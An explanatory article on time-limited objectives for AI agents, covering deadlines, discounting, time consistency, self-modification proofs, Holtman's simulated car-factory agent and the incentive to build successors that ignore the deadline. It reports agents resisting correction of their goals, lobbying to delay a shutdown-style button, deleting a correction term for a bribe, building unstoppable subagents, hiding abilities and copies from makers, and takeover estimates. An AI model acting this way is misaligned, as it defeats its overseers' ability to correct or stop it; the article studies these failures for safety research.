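# Time-Limited Objectives for AI Agents: Successor Agents, Uncertain Clocks and Proposed Designs

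## What a time-limited objective is and what it is meant to prevent

A time-limited objective is a goal for an artificial agent that counts only what happens before a deadline. For example, a trading program's goal might be to make as much money as possible by the end of today, regardless of tomorrow's balance. People who worry about very capable AI systems often return to this idea because the plans they fear most are slow ones, in which an agent gathers money and influence, conceals what it is doing, and waits until nobody can stop it. The agent would gain nothing from such a plan if it could succeed only after the deadline.

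### Agents, utility and successors

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events. The agent picks the actions with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each course of events is. Saying that an agent "cares" about something means only that the number depends on it.

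Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do. The agent usually receives a reward at each step, and its utility is the sum of the rewards over some period. The agent's horizon is how far into the future events count towards that sum.

Agents can also build agents. A successor is any agent that an agent builds or turns itself into, and one that works alongside its maker is also called a subagent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that any agent that is part of its own environment, and has versatile enough means of acting on it, could in principle rewrite its own source code. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats building a successor and staying the same over time as nearly the same problem, since for an agent inside the world, its future self is part of the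 environment.

### The broomstick and the cauldron

Most of what follows uses an example from Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia with many articles on AI alignment. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. When Mickey tries to destroy it, it repairs itself and starts building subagents, which also keep pouring.

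Arbital adds a time limit: Mickey wants the job done by 1 pm. One way to write the broomstick's utility function is then

U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full at 1 pm, and U = 0 otherwise.

This goal looks modest. It involves one cauldron and one afternoon, and its score has a maximum that a few buckets of water seem enough to reach.

### Forms of time limit

"Time-limited" covers several formulas that lead to different agent behaviour, and the table compares them. Here r(k) is the reward at step k, and the middle column gives the quantity whose expected value the agent maximises when it chooses at step k. The example in the last column is set at 12:30. The broomstick earns a reward for every minute the cauldron is full, except in the row for the state at one time.

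| Form | What the agent maximises at step k | What counts for the broomstick at 12:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline T | r(k) + r(k+1) + … + r(T) | The thirty minutes until 1 pm |
| Sliding horizon of h steps | r(k) + r(k+1) + … + r(k+h−1) | With h set to an hour, everything until 1:30 |
| Geometric discounting, with γ between 0 and 1 | r(k) + γ r(k+1) + γ² r(k+2) + … | Every later minute, each a little less than the one before |
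| State at one time T | u(state of the world at T) | Whether the cauldron is full at 1 pm |
| Reward within an episode | r(k) + r(k+1) + … + r(last step of this episode) | The minutes until this job ends |

With a fixed deadline, the time that counts shrinks as the agent runs. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) shows how to compute the behaviour of an agent that acts for exactly n steps, by counting backwards. With no steps left, every state of the world has value zero. With one more step available, a state's value is the best average total the agent can get by adding the reward for its next action to the value of the resulting state, already calculated for one fewer step. Payoffs after the last step are never counted. The practical difficulty is choosing the last step. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which models an idealised all-purpose agent mathematically,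 notes that a fixed horizon is the right choice when the agent's lifetime is known, but that the lifetime usually isn't known, because how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how good its output is.

A sliding horizon has no such last step. At noon the broomstick looks ahead to 1 pm, and at 12:30 it looks ahead to 1:30, so some future outcomes always count. It also lacks time consistency, because the plan that ranked best at noon may no longer rank best at 12:30. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* uses "finite horizon planner" for an agent that looks a fixed number of stages ahead, and "myopic" for one that looks only one stage ahead.

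Geometric discounting multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. When γ is between 0 and 1, the weight halves over a fixed number of steps, called the half-life, which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. Every future reward keeps some weight, so this is not strictly a deadline. When γ = 0, only the present step counts, and Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, calls such agents "time-limited myopic".

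*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a measure that helps compare time limits and discounting schemes. This measure, the effective horizon, is the number of steps that hold all but some small fraction of the weight the agent gives to the future. For a fixed deadline with sixty equally weighted minutes to go, 90 per cent of the weight lies in the next 54 minutes, and with ten to go it lies in the next nine. Under geometric discounting, 99 per cent of the weight always lies within about the next 6.6 half-lives. Some other kinds of discounting set no limit at all, because the effective horizon keeps growing as the agent runs. If the weight of a reward falls with the square of the step number, an agent that has run for a thousand steps gives half its weight to the next thousand, and after a million steps it gives half to the next million.

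If utility depends only on the state at one time, earlier events affect it only through what is still visible at that time. Arbital's broomstick could empty and refill the cauldron ten times before 1 pm without lowering its score.

An episode is a bounded period of interaction, after which someone totals the agent's rewards. It can end at a set time or at an event, such as the broomstick putting down its bucket. If it ends at an event, the agent has some control over when that happens.

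### What makes something a deadline

Engineers were writing about deadlines for agents long before anyone proposed them as a safety measure. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), wanted to design the best program for a machine that has to decide in limited time, such as a mail sorter that must route each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. For that they needed an exact definition. A task has a fixed deadline at a time t_d if two conditions hold:

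- Finishing at any moment before t_d yields the same utility, so there is no bonus for being early.
- Nothing the agent does after t_d affects utility. More exactly, if one history is at least as good as another at the deadline, it is still at least as good at any later time.

Both conditions are about utility. Russell and Subramanian remark that a deadline is mainly a constraint on the utility function, though one might expect it to be part of the description of the environment. They compare a deadline with a starter's pistol. Each picks out a moment, and the difference between them is how much it is worth to act before or after that moment.

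This matters a good deal for safety. At 1 pm nothing happens to the broomstick. It has the same strength, the same bucket and the same ability to build more broomsticks as it had at 12:59; all that has changed is that its actions no longer move its score. A deadline in this sense is a different thing from an off switch, although people who suggest one often seem to picture the other. (The safety argument also needs only the condition about what happens after t_d. A broomstick that earns a reward for each minute the cauldron is full does get a bonus for being early, and it still has nothing to gain after 1 pm.)

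The mail sorter also shows what an episode involves. Russell and Subramanian assume that the environment resets to a fresh random state after each letter, so nothing the machine does to one letter makes the next one easier. Doing well on each letter separately is then the same as doing well over the whole day. A workshop doesn't reset, so water left on the floor in one episode is still there when the next begins. An agent that scores each episode separately is designed to ignore this real connection between them.

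### Why the broomstick keeps pouring before 1 pm

Suppose the deadline works perfectly, and the broomstick stops dead at 1 pm. It still has a reason to flood the workshop first.

The broomstick's utility is either 1 or 0, so its expected utility is the probability that the cauldron will be full at 1 pm. Suppose that by 12:20 the cauldron looks full, and the broomstick puts that probability at 0.999. The remaining 0.001 covers possibilities such as a faulty camera or a corrupted memory of the last hour. Another bucket might raise the probability to 0.9992, a second camera might raise it to 0.9995, and a guard on the door to keep Mickey from tipping the cauldron over might raise it slightly more. These figures are invented, but such precautions would raise the probability. Arbital cites Cromwell's rule, which holds that a sensible reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to a claim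 about the world. Some more laborious policy therefore always has a slightly higher expected utility, and the broomstick prefers it because effort doesn't reduce its utility. The deadline limits these efforts to the remaining forty minutes but doesn't remove the incentive for them.

Arbital suggests having the broomstick accept any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 and stop searching. This prevents an endless search for better policies, but it still allows bad ones, since flooding the workshop also meets that threshold.

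### The argument that slow plans stop paying

The case for a time limit is that it removes the reward for patience, not that it makes an agent harmless. The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* argues that a deceptive agent gives up some utility now and in the near future to get much more later, once it has conceived the deception and carried it out. If its utility function drops to zero before then and stays there, the agent gives up that utility and gets nothing in return. The post also suggests that an AI built only to answer questions would have no use for such a scheme itself, and might tell its operators about it if doing so earned it something sooner.

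In *Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, the pseudonymous forum writer EulersApprentice considered a time-limited objective that uses geometric discounting, so each half-life of delay halves the present value of a payoff. The example is an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter. Adding a couple of orders of magnitude for the advantage of being left undisturbed makes taking over the world worth about 10³⁰ times what the agent could otherwise expect. Because 10³⁰ is about 2¹⁰⁰, a delay of a hundred half-lives cancels that gain. If the fastest possible takeover takes longer than that, the agent does better making paperclips the ordinary way. EulersApprentice offered this as a Fermi estimate, meant for prototypes, with a half-life of perhaps one second that developers could lengthen as their confidence grew.

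The estimate is sturdier in one respect than it looks. In symbols (the arithmetic from here on is not in the post), a takeover that multiplies the payoff by M after a delay d is worth pursuing, with half-life h, when

M × 2^(−d/h) > 1, which is the same as d < h × log₂ M.

The threshold grows in proportion to the logarithm of the prize's size. Even if 10³⁰ is far too low and the true figure is 10⁶⁰, the threshold only doubles, to two hundred half-lives.

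The protection depends on the length of the half-life. With a half-life of one second, the agent ignores any takeover that needs more than a hundred seconds. At one hour, the threshold is a little over four days, and at one day it is a hundred days. EulersApprentice imagined a scheme that begins with a ten-minute phone call and takes half a year to mature; the agent would pass that up only if its half-life were shorter than about 44 hours. An agent with a half-life of a few seconds is hard to use for anything, so developers will be under pressure to choose longer half-lives, which give less protection.

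The inequality also assumes that the agent must give up all its ordinary production to attempt the takeover. If it gives up only a millionth of that production, the threshold rises by another twenty half-lives. If it gives up nothing, there is no threshold, because a discounted payoff is never zero, as a commenter on the post pointed out. A fixed deadline works better here because any payoff after T is worth exactly zero, so the agent gains nothing from a takeover that succeeds after T, even if it can attempt one without giving up any production.

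### Objections

Other objections soon followed. The simplest is that a very capable agent might do enormous damage in a few hours. A hundred half-lives, or the time until T, is safe only if the agent cannot do something terrible within it. Nobody knows how long a system much more capable than its designers would need to take over. The designers have to guess the fastest route, which the system may be better at finding than they are.

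An agent that plans only for the short term can still accumulate power. If the machines, money and computing power that help it make paperclips this minute also leave it better placed in the next, its power grows as a by-product of short-sighted behaviour, and no amount of discounting discourages this. If the agent instead has to choose between making paperclips and building up power, discounting does discourage it from building up power, but only if power grows slowly enough. An agent whose power doubles in less than one half-life gains by investing, because its power grows faster than the discount reduces the value of future paperclips. Formal work supports the general point that shortening the horizon changes which actions seek power, rather than simply reducing power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which measures power roughly by how well an agent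 could do from a given position across many possible reward functions, proves that how strongly an action seeks power depends on the discount rate. With γ = 0, and when actions have certain results, the most power-seeking actions are those that lead to the positions with the most options immediately open. With γ = 1, staying put is as power-seeking as anything else the agent can do.

A time-limited agent gives no weight to harm or benefit after its deadline, so it has no reason to leave things in a good state. At 12:59 the broomstick has no reason to spare the furniture, the water supply or the apprentice, and Arbital notes that its goal would permit it to destroy the world after 1 pm. One reader of EulersApprentice's post imagined an impatient AI that throws a brick at its maker because it wants to throw a brick and the impact is only two seconds away. EulersApprentice accepted that outcome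 because a thrown brick is better than an agent patient enough to take over the world, and it gives the maker some evidence about what was wrong with the utility function. That trade is reasonable if the agent can do nothing worse than throw bricks, which depends on how fast it can act.

Another reader expected any competent agent to notice that the discount was holding it back and remove it. EulersApprentice had the better argument. The discount is part of what the agent cares about, and an agent that cares about results now would get fewer immediate results by making itself patient. The agent therefore has no motive to remove its own time limit, but two other problems undermine the proposal. An agent with a deadline has no reason to give the same deadline to the agents it builds or turns itself into. And an agent that is unsure what time it is keeps acting as though the deadline had not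 passed.

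## Proofs and simulations of agents that can change their own objectives

EulersApprentice's claim that an impatient agent has no motive to make itself patient is true for some time limits but not others. An agent with a fixed deadline or a geometric discount gains nothing by switching to a different time limit. An agent with a sliding horizon often gains, and would even give something up to switch. The difference is that fixed deadlines and geometric discounts are time-consistent, meaning that the agent's later self still wants to carry out the plan its earlier self thought best.

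### Which time limits an agent would want to change

People often lack time consistency where money is concerned. Many prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, yet thirty days later they would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use this example to introduce an exact definition. Write w(k, t) for the weight that an agent gives, at step k, to a reward at step t. At step k the agent maximises the expected value of

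w(k, k) r(k) + w(k, k+1) r(k+1) + w(k, k+2) r(k+2) + …

The weights are time consistent if, in every possible environment and after every history, the agent would choose the same action with its current weights as with its weights from an earlier step. Because this condition covers every possible environment, an agent can fail it without ever having problems in practice. Many game-playing programs use a sliding horizon, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think serious reversals are rare in such programs, presumably because few games have the pattern of rewards that would cause them.

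Their main theorem identifies all the consistent weights. An agent is time consistent exactly when, for each step k, there is a number α(k) such that

w(k, t) = α(k) × w(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

As the agent gets older, it can multiply all its remaining weights by the same positive number without changing how it ranks plans. If it changes their proportions, some of its preferences will reverse. Suppose that at step 1 the agent gives a reward at step 5 twice the weight of a reward at step 6, but by step 5 it gives them equal weight. If the choice is between a reward of 2 at step 5 and a reward of 3 at step 6, the agent prefers the 2 at step 1, because 2 × 2 is more than 3, but at step 5 it prefers the 3. A reversal like this is possible whenever the proportions change, because some pair of rewards will have a ratio between the old proportion and the new one.

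The theorem gives a short proof of an older result. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent sliding discount. A discount is sliding if a reward's weight depends only on how far away the reward is. With a sliding discount, the weight an agent gives at step 2 to a reward at step t+1 equals the weight it gives at step 1 to a reward at step t. If the discount is also time-consistent, that weight equals α(2) times the weight the agent gives at step 1 to a reward at step t+1. Each step-1 weight is therefore the previous one divided by α(2), so the discount is geometric with γ = 1/α(2).

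Strotz's result covers only sliding discounts, so it does not rule out every kind of time limit. Lattimore and Hutter let the weights change with the agent's age, which makes it easy to keep them consistent by assigning each date a weight once and never changing it. A fixed deadline does this with a weight of 1 for every date up to T and 0 for every later date. At both noon and 12:30, the broomstick gives 12:45 and 12:55 equal weight and gives 1:10 none. A broomstick with a sliding horizon of one hour gives 12:45 a weight of 1 and 1:10 a weight of 0 at noon, but at 12:30 it gives both a weight of 1. Its weights are inconsistent because multiplying the noon weights by a constant cannot produce the 12:30 weights.

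*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes a version of the same point for an agent with a known lifetime of m cycles in a fully known environment. A policy that maximises total reward from cycle 1 to cycle m also maximises reward from any later cycle k to cycle m, among policies that would have led to the same history. These policies all collected the same rewards before k, so their totals can differ only in the rewards from k onwards. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give their agents a fixed lifetime because a sliding horizon of fixed size would make them inconsistent. They regard inconsistency as a planning error in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

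However, the theorem applies to an agent with a fixed deadline T only up to T, because Lattimore and Hutter require the agent to give positive weight at every step to at least one reward still to come.

### A sliding-horizon agent that would replace itself

In an invented example, an agent counts only rewards from the current step and the next one. At step 2, it can take a reward of 1 or wait and receive 3 at step 3. There are no other rewards in its environment.

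| Who is choosing | Steps that count | Value of taking the 1 | Value of waiting for the 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent at step 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The same agent at step 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A replacement with its deadline fixed at step 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At step 1, the agent prefers to take the reward of 1, because the reward of 3 arrives too late to count. By step 2 its horizon has moved, so the 3 counts and the agent waits for it. If the agent can foresee this at step 1, it expects a value of 0 if it leaves itself unchanged and 1 if it becomes an agent whose deadline is fixed at step 2, so it would give up any reward smaller than 1 to make the change. Any other replacement that took the 1 would be equally good by the agent's step 1 objective, whatever that replacement did from step 3 onwards. If the designers had given the agent a deadline fixed at step 2 or step 3 from the start,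 it would have kept to its original plan and had no reason to replace itself.

The same pattern can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent can collect a reward once, at a time of its choosing. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only rewards from the current step and the next compares 1/2 with 2/3 and waits. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it continues this way without ever collecting. A geometric discounter collects after finitely many steps; with γ = 0.9 (a value chosen here for illustration), it does so at the third. An agent with a fixed deadline T waits until T and collects T/(T+1).

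An agent that knows it is inconsistent but cannot rewrite itself can instead treat its later selves as opponents in a game with one player per step. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1, or take 1 and then choose between 3 at step 2 and a pair of rewards, 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. Its first self weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so it values taking the 4 at 8, taking 1 and then the 3 at 5, and taking 1 and then the pair at 9. It prefers the last of these, but its second self weights steps 2 and 3 at 3 and 1, values the immediate 3 at 9 and the pair at 6, and would take the 3. Moving on would therefore get the first self only 5, so it takes the 4 at step 1.

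Lattimore and Hutter prove that a policy from which no single self would want to deviate always exists, but there may be several. The cashing-in environment has exactly two, one that cashes in at odd steps and one that cashes in at even steps, and they yield different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity a further reason to use consistent weights. They also prove that an agent's loss, judged by its first self's weights, is at most a sum of the differences between its weights at different times, so rounding errors in a geometric discount do little harm. This reassurance does not extend to a sliding horizon, because its weights jump between 0 and 1.

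*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers what a highly capable agent would do about its own inconsistent preferences. Its example agent values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday the agent learns that on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is worth 8 to it and the 30 is worth 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 15, so it takes the 16.

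They propose dividing by one plus the delay plus the number of days since the agent changed itself. Under that rule, the agent values the two rewards at 8 and 10 on Tuesday, as it did on Monday, so it waits. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem relies on the same method, in which the agent ties its weights to fixed dates so that they no longer shift as time passes. This made the agent less patient in the two-step example, but here it makes the agent more patient, because the unmodified agent would have taken the earlier reward. A designer who gives an agent an inconsistent time limit therefore can't assume that the agent's own repair will favor a shorter one.

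The agent may also constrain its future self instead of changing its utility function. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine it cutting its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupting the information its later self receives, so that following the old plan would work better than trusting its own judgement. Their other reasons for an agent not to rewrite itself straight away include safeguards its makers have installed and a wish to hide the ability from them. Another is that, under relativity, time passes at different rates for an agent and for its copy on a fast spacecraft, so "days since the change" may have no single value.

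These possibilities are supported by examples rather than theorems. Miller and Yampolskiy also expect that a utility function that emerges unplanned will "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. That would follow if training picked discount functions at random, but it isn't clear that it does. Their advice to choose time-consistent preferences when possible doesn't depend on this estimate.

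### Which changes a rational agent accepts

Time consistency removes one motive for self-modification, but whether an agent then leaves its objective alone depends on how it evaluates a change. Everitt and colleagues proved theorems about this using a 2016 model in which every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other names the program the agent will run at the next step or, in a second version of the model, the utility function it will have. An agent leaves itself unchanged by naming what it already has. It can switch programs freely at any step, which overstates what a real agent could do. Everitt and colleagues assumed this so that a safety result would also apply to less able agents. Learning from experience does not count as self-modification here, because an agent that updates its estimates is still following the same program.

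The model separates three kinds of agent by the way they value the future.

| Agent | Utility function that values later events | Program it expects to choose later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one or the new one | Changes its utility function to one that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent to changing itself |
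| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will actually have by then | Accepts only changes that cost nothing by its present utility function |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent with a program that plays chess through a text interface. The program finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Since it values the future by the utility function it will have then, no plan scores higher than typing the command. After that, it only has to keep anyone from changing the function back. A time limit does not prevent this, because the limit is part of the utility function that the agent replaces.

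The ignorant agent values the future by its current goal but wrongly predicts that its current program will keep choosing its actions, even when it has just selected a different program to replace it. Every self-modification therefore looks equally good to it, so it may accidentally make a change that ruins it.

The realistic agent makes neither mistake, and the main theorem is about it. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs and its original utility function depend only on what happens in the world, and not on which programs the agent has named along the way. It also assumes that the original program chooses optimally by the realistic standard. Then at every step t, whatever the agent has observed so far,

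Q₁(h, the action chosen by the program running at t) = Q₁(h, the action the original program would have chosen).

Here h is the history that the agent's successive programs have produced. Q₁ is the expected utility, under the original utility function, of taking an action after h, given the program that the action selects for the next step. However often the agent has rewritten itself, its actions are worth as much under the original utility function as if it had never done so.

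The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the program running now is optimal and considers naming a next program that would choose a worse action after some observation. The agent's beliefs give every observation a positive probability, so naming that program has a strictly lower expected utility than naming the original one, and an optimal program won't do it. The next program is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to each later step.

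The equation is about value, so it permits many changes. An earlier result by Hibbard, from 2012, showed only that some optimal program never modifies itself, and it relied on the assumption that an agent changes itself only when it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement is true even of ignorant agents. Their own theorem holds however the agent breaks ties. When options tie, the agent loses nothing by its original goal whichever it picks, and they describe the permitted changes as "essentially harmless". These include rewrites that make the program faster and rewrites that affect only events the original goal ignores, which for an agent with a deadline include everything after the deadline. The theorem also doesn't determine how a program would behave after histories that the agent never reaches.

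The agent in the two-step example satisfies the theorem even though it replaces itself. Its original goal at step 1 covers steps 1 and 2, and the replacement serves that goal perfectly. The theorem protects only the goal the agent has when it makes the change, not the designers' intended rule for sliding the horizon forward.

Protecting the present goal is a problem when that goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If Mickey wanted to move the broomstick's deadline from 1 pm to 3 pm, and the new goal would make it save water until the afternoon, the broomstick would have a reason to stop him.

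### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the 2016 model and relaxed that assumption. Their central case is an agent whose plan, judged at the start, falls short of the best possible discounted utility by at most a small amount ε. If such an agent can rewrite itself, the expected loss at step t, compared with keeping the original program, can be as large as

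ε / γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1−γ),

when the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step. They show that some agents come within a factor of γ of this bound.

The growth comes from discounting. At the start, the agent gives a loss at step t only γ^(t−1) of its full weight. A program that will do badly much later looks almost as good as one that won't, so an agent with a tolerance of ε may pick it. The loss it can tolerate doubles with every half-life. If ε is a millionth of the most the agent could ever earn, the guarantee rules nothing out after about twenty half-lives, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. (The conversion to half-lives is not in the paper.) With the one-second half-life that EulersApprentice suggested for prototypes, that is twenty seconds. Shortening the half-life makes slow takeovers less attractive, but the same discounting lets an imperfect agent drift from its original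 goal sooner.

How much this matters depends on why the designers used a discount. Tětek and colleagues observe that it is not a problem for someone who cares only about discounted utility, since the loss measured from the start never exceeds ε. But it is a serious problem for someone who added the discount for convenience and still cares about the long run. People who propose time limits as a safety measure belong to this second group, because they care a great deal about what happens after the limit. However, the bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents approach it.

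Tětek and colleagues also found better results for agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or the wrong discount factor. In all three cases the loss has a ceiling that does not rise with time, and self-modification does not raise it. Such an agent has a settled view of what is good and never chooses a successor that looks worse by that view.

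The wrong discount factor is the case closest to a time limit, because a time-limited agent is one whose makers have deliberately made it more impatient than they are. Suppose the agent's half-life is h steps and the half-life its designers would endorse is H. When both are long, the paper's bound comes to about

2^(1 − h/H) − 1

as a share of the most the agent could earn by the designers' discount. (This form is again a restatement.) An agent with nine-tenths of the right half-life can lose at most about 7 per cent, an agent with half of it 41 per cent, and an agent with a tenth of it 87 per cent. The worst case is a choice between full reward for the next h steps followed by nothing, and nothing for h steps followed by full reward for ever. The agent is indifferent between the two, and its designers, being more patient, prefer the second.

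For a safety time limit, the ratio h/H will be tiny (seconds against decades), so the upper bound on the loss is close to the largest loss possible. The result therefore gives little assurance that an impatient agent will serve its makers well. It does show that a perfect optimiser with a geometric discount doesn't get worse by rewriting itself.

### A simulated agent and its successors

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) examines successors by computing what an agent would do in a small artificial world. A corrigible agent does not resist authorised people who want to change its goals or switch it off. The agent in this world runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, build nine petrol cars and use its remaining effort to lobby, or do nothing. A petrol car earns it 2 and an electric car earns it 1. The people come to dislike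 petrol cars, and unless someone lobbies them, they press a button at the end of step 6 that makes each petrol car earn −2 from then on.

The agent does not learn. The simulator gives it perfect knowledge of its world and picks the best of all possible courses of action, using a discount factor of 0.9. With no power to lobby, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards. With some power, it lobbies to delay the button press, and if each lobbying action delays the press by one and a half steps or more, the people never press the button during the run. Holtman removed this incentive by adding a correction term. When the people press the button, the agent receives a reward equal to what it would have expected to receive without the press, minus what it now expects to receive. Its total reward then does not depend on whether or when the people press the button.

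Holtman then let this corrected agent rewrite itself. The agent's reward function is part of the simulated world, and at step 3 the agent gains an action that replaces this function while producing as many cars as usual. Holtman calls a new reward function "materially different" if it leads the successor to choose actions that no longer maximise the value of the original one. A reward function can therefore change without being materially different, as long as the successor behaves the same way. In the simulations, the agent was indifferent to changing the pre-button reward for an electric car from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5. Petrol cars still earned 2, so the successor would go on building them. The agent refused to raise the reward for an electric car to 2 or more.

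The agent refused the change at exactly 2 because the successor would then be indifferent between the two kinds of car, and the simulator values an indifferent successor by the worst action it might take. With a more optimistic tie-breaking rule, the agent would have accepted the change. Similarly, the agent accepted a rise in the post-button reward for petrol cars from −2 to 0.5, which is still less than an electric car earns, but refused a rise to 1.

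Holtman found that a bribe could make the agent delete its own correction term. In this simulation, a visitor called the Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars at step 3 if it deletes the term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its successor resumed lobbying. This doesn't contradict the theorem on realistic agents, because the theorem assumes that the world doesn't respond to self-modifications, and the Cat rewards one. Holtman also tried a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. This raised the bribe needed by 5,000 cars, to 5,006, because each car is worth 2. But with a large penalty, the agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, and anyone can extort a couple of cars from it with a barely credible threat to tamper with the function.

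In another run, the agent could build a second petrol-car line controlled by a subagent. It could choose a subagent that stops when told to or one that never stops, at the same cost. The corrected agent was indifferent between them. Until the button is pressed, it plans as if that will never happen, so it has no reason to avoid a subagent that can't be stopped. The original agent, which still lobbied, built the stoppable version because it expected to lose money on petrol cars after the button was pressed.

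Holtman restored the preference for a stoppable line with another penalty, which applies whenever an agent pursuing the post-button goal would be unable to earn a minimum amount. This penalty did not cover a subagent that makes only petrol engines, because the post-button goal counts only finished cars. Holtman's answer is partly that agents in an uncertain world will usually want to keep control of what they build, since they might need to redirect it later. That seems plausible for an agent that expects to need its subagents for a long time, but it is a weaker reason for one that expects its objective to end within hours.

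### Assumptions and open cases

All these agents know which of their actions would change them and how, which is the first assumption Everitt and colleagues would like to relax. An agent that has to discover the effects of tampering with itself could damage its objective without choosing to, much as the ignorant agent does. Their model also treats the agent's program as separate from the world it acts on. Tětek and colleagues point out that there is no clear definition of self-modification for an agent that is part of its environment. A program that writes a better program and runs it on another machine has arguably not modified itself, and the 2016 theorem does not separately represent a successor that works alongside its maker. Holtman's simulations do include such successors, but Holtman left changes to the discount factor out of the model to keep the notation short, so no simulated agent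 could alter its own time limit.

The largest gap in the proofs is their treatment of time. The 2016 theorem uses a geometric discount over an endless future, not a deadline. Tětek and colleagues remark that the theorem holds for any horizon. The equation does, but with a fixed deadline T, both sides are zero after T, so they are equal whatever the agent has become by then. Tětek and colleagues leave the finite, undiscounted case for imperfect agents to future work. The proofs therefore show that a rational agent with a fixed deadline will build successors that serve it well until T, but they do not determine which of those successors it will build.

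## Why a deadline gives no reason to build successors that share it

An agent with a fixed deadline T judges a successor the way it judges anything else, by what it expects to happen before T. Write h for a possible course of events up to T, u(h) for its utility, and P(h | s) for the probability the agent gives to h if it builds successor s. Building s is then worth

V(s) = the sum, over every h, of P(h | s) × u(h).

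Nothing in this sum refers to a moment after T. If two successors make every course of events up to T equally probable, they are worth exactly the same. One might switch itself off at T and the other might go on to wreck the planet, and the agent would have no preference between them. (They needn't even bring about the same events, as long as the averages come out equal.)

### How a small cost settles the choice

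Faced with an exact tie, the agent might happen to build the safer successor. But exact ties are rare, because building a successor takes time and materials that the agent could have used for something else before T. Call what the successor achieves by T its result, R(s), and what the agent gives up by T to build it its cost, c(s). Then V(s) = R(s) − c(s), and the agent prefers a successor that never stops to one that stops at T when

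c(stopping) − c(never stopping) > R(stopping) − R(never stopping).

If the agent leaves the deadline out, the left side is what it saves and the right side is what it loses before T.

At 12:20 the cauldron looks full, and the broomstick is considering building a helper to guard it. Suppose a helper with no stopping time would bring the probability of a full cauldron at 1 pm to 0.999500. A helper that stops at 1 pm also needs a clock and a rule for reading it. Fitting them leaves the cauldron unguarded for ten more seconds, which lowers the probability by 0.000010. The clock might also run fast and stop the helper too soon, which lowers it by another 0.000001. The stopping helper therefore gives a probability of 0.999489. These figures are invented, and only their order matters. A broomstick that maximises this probability will build the helper that never stops, however small the difference,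 even if that helper is certain to flood the village at 1:05 pm.

Telling the broomstick to accept anything above 0.95 doesn't help, since both helpers pass. Stuart Armstrong, who researches how to control AI systems, came close to this point in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer is an agent that aims only for its expected utility to reach a target, such as, in one of Armstrong's examples, being 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips. A reader replied that what a satisficer might build is a bigger problem than what it might become. Building a minion that gathers resources without limit is often a simple way to reach a modest target, and the minion may carry on unsupervised after its maker has reached that target.

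The same thing can happen inside one agent. Arbital warns that a limited overall goal doesn't make every subprocess limited. A routine that tries to maximize memory efficiency has no natural stopping point, whatever goal it was meant to serve.

### When the cheap successor does share the deadline

This argument depends heavily on successors without a deadline being easier to build than successors with one, and the reverse could be true. Things made with little effort often don't last. If the broomstick needs a helper for forty minutes, it may tie one together out of twigs that fall apart by two o'clock. In software, a loop that runs forever is usually shorter than one that checks the time on each pass, but the easiest successor to make is often a copy, and copying an agent copies its deadline too.

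A newcomer to the forum LessWrong relied on this when proposing an agent that would make as much money as possible for one day and then shut itself down. The newcomer conceded that the agent might hide copies of itself, but argued that the copies would have no reason to pursue anything beyond the deadline. That is right for exact copies if the designers wrote the deadline as a date. If they wrote it as "one hour after starting", a copy that the broomstick starts at 12:50 has until 1:50, and a further copy started at 1:40 has until 2:40. The pouring can continue indefinitely this way, even though each copy stays within its own time limit.

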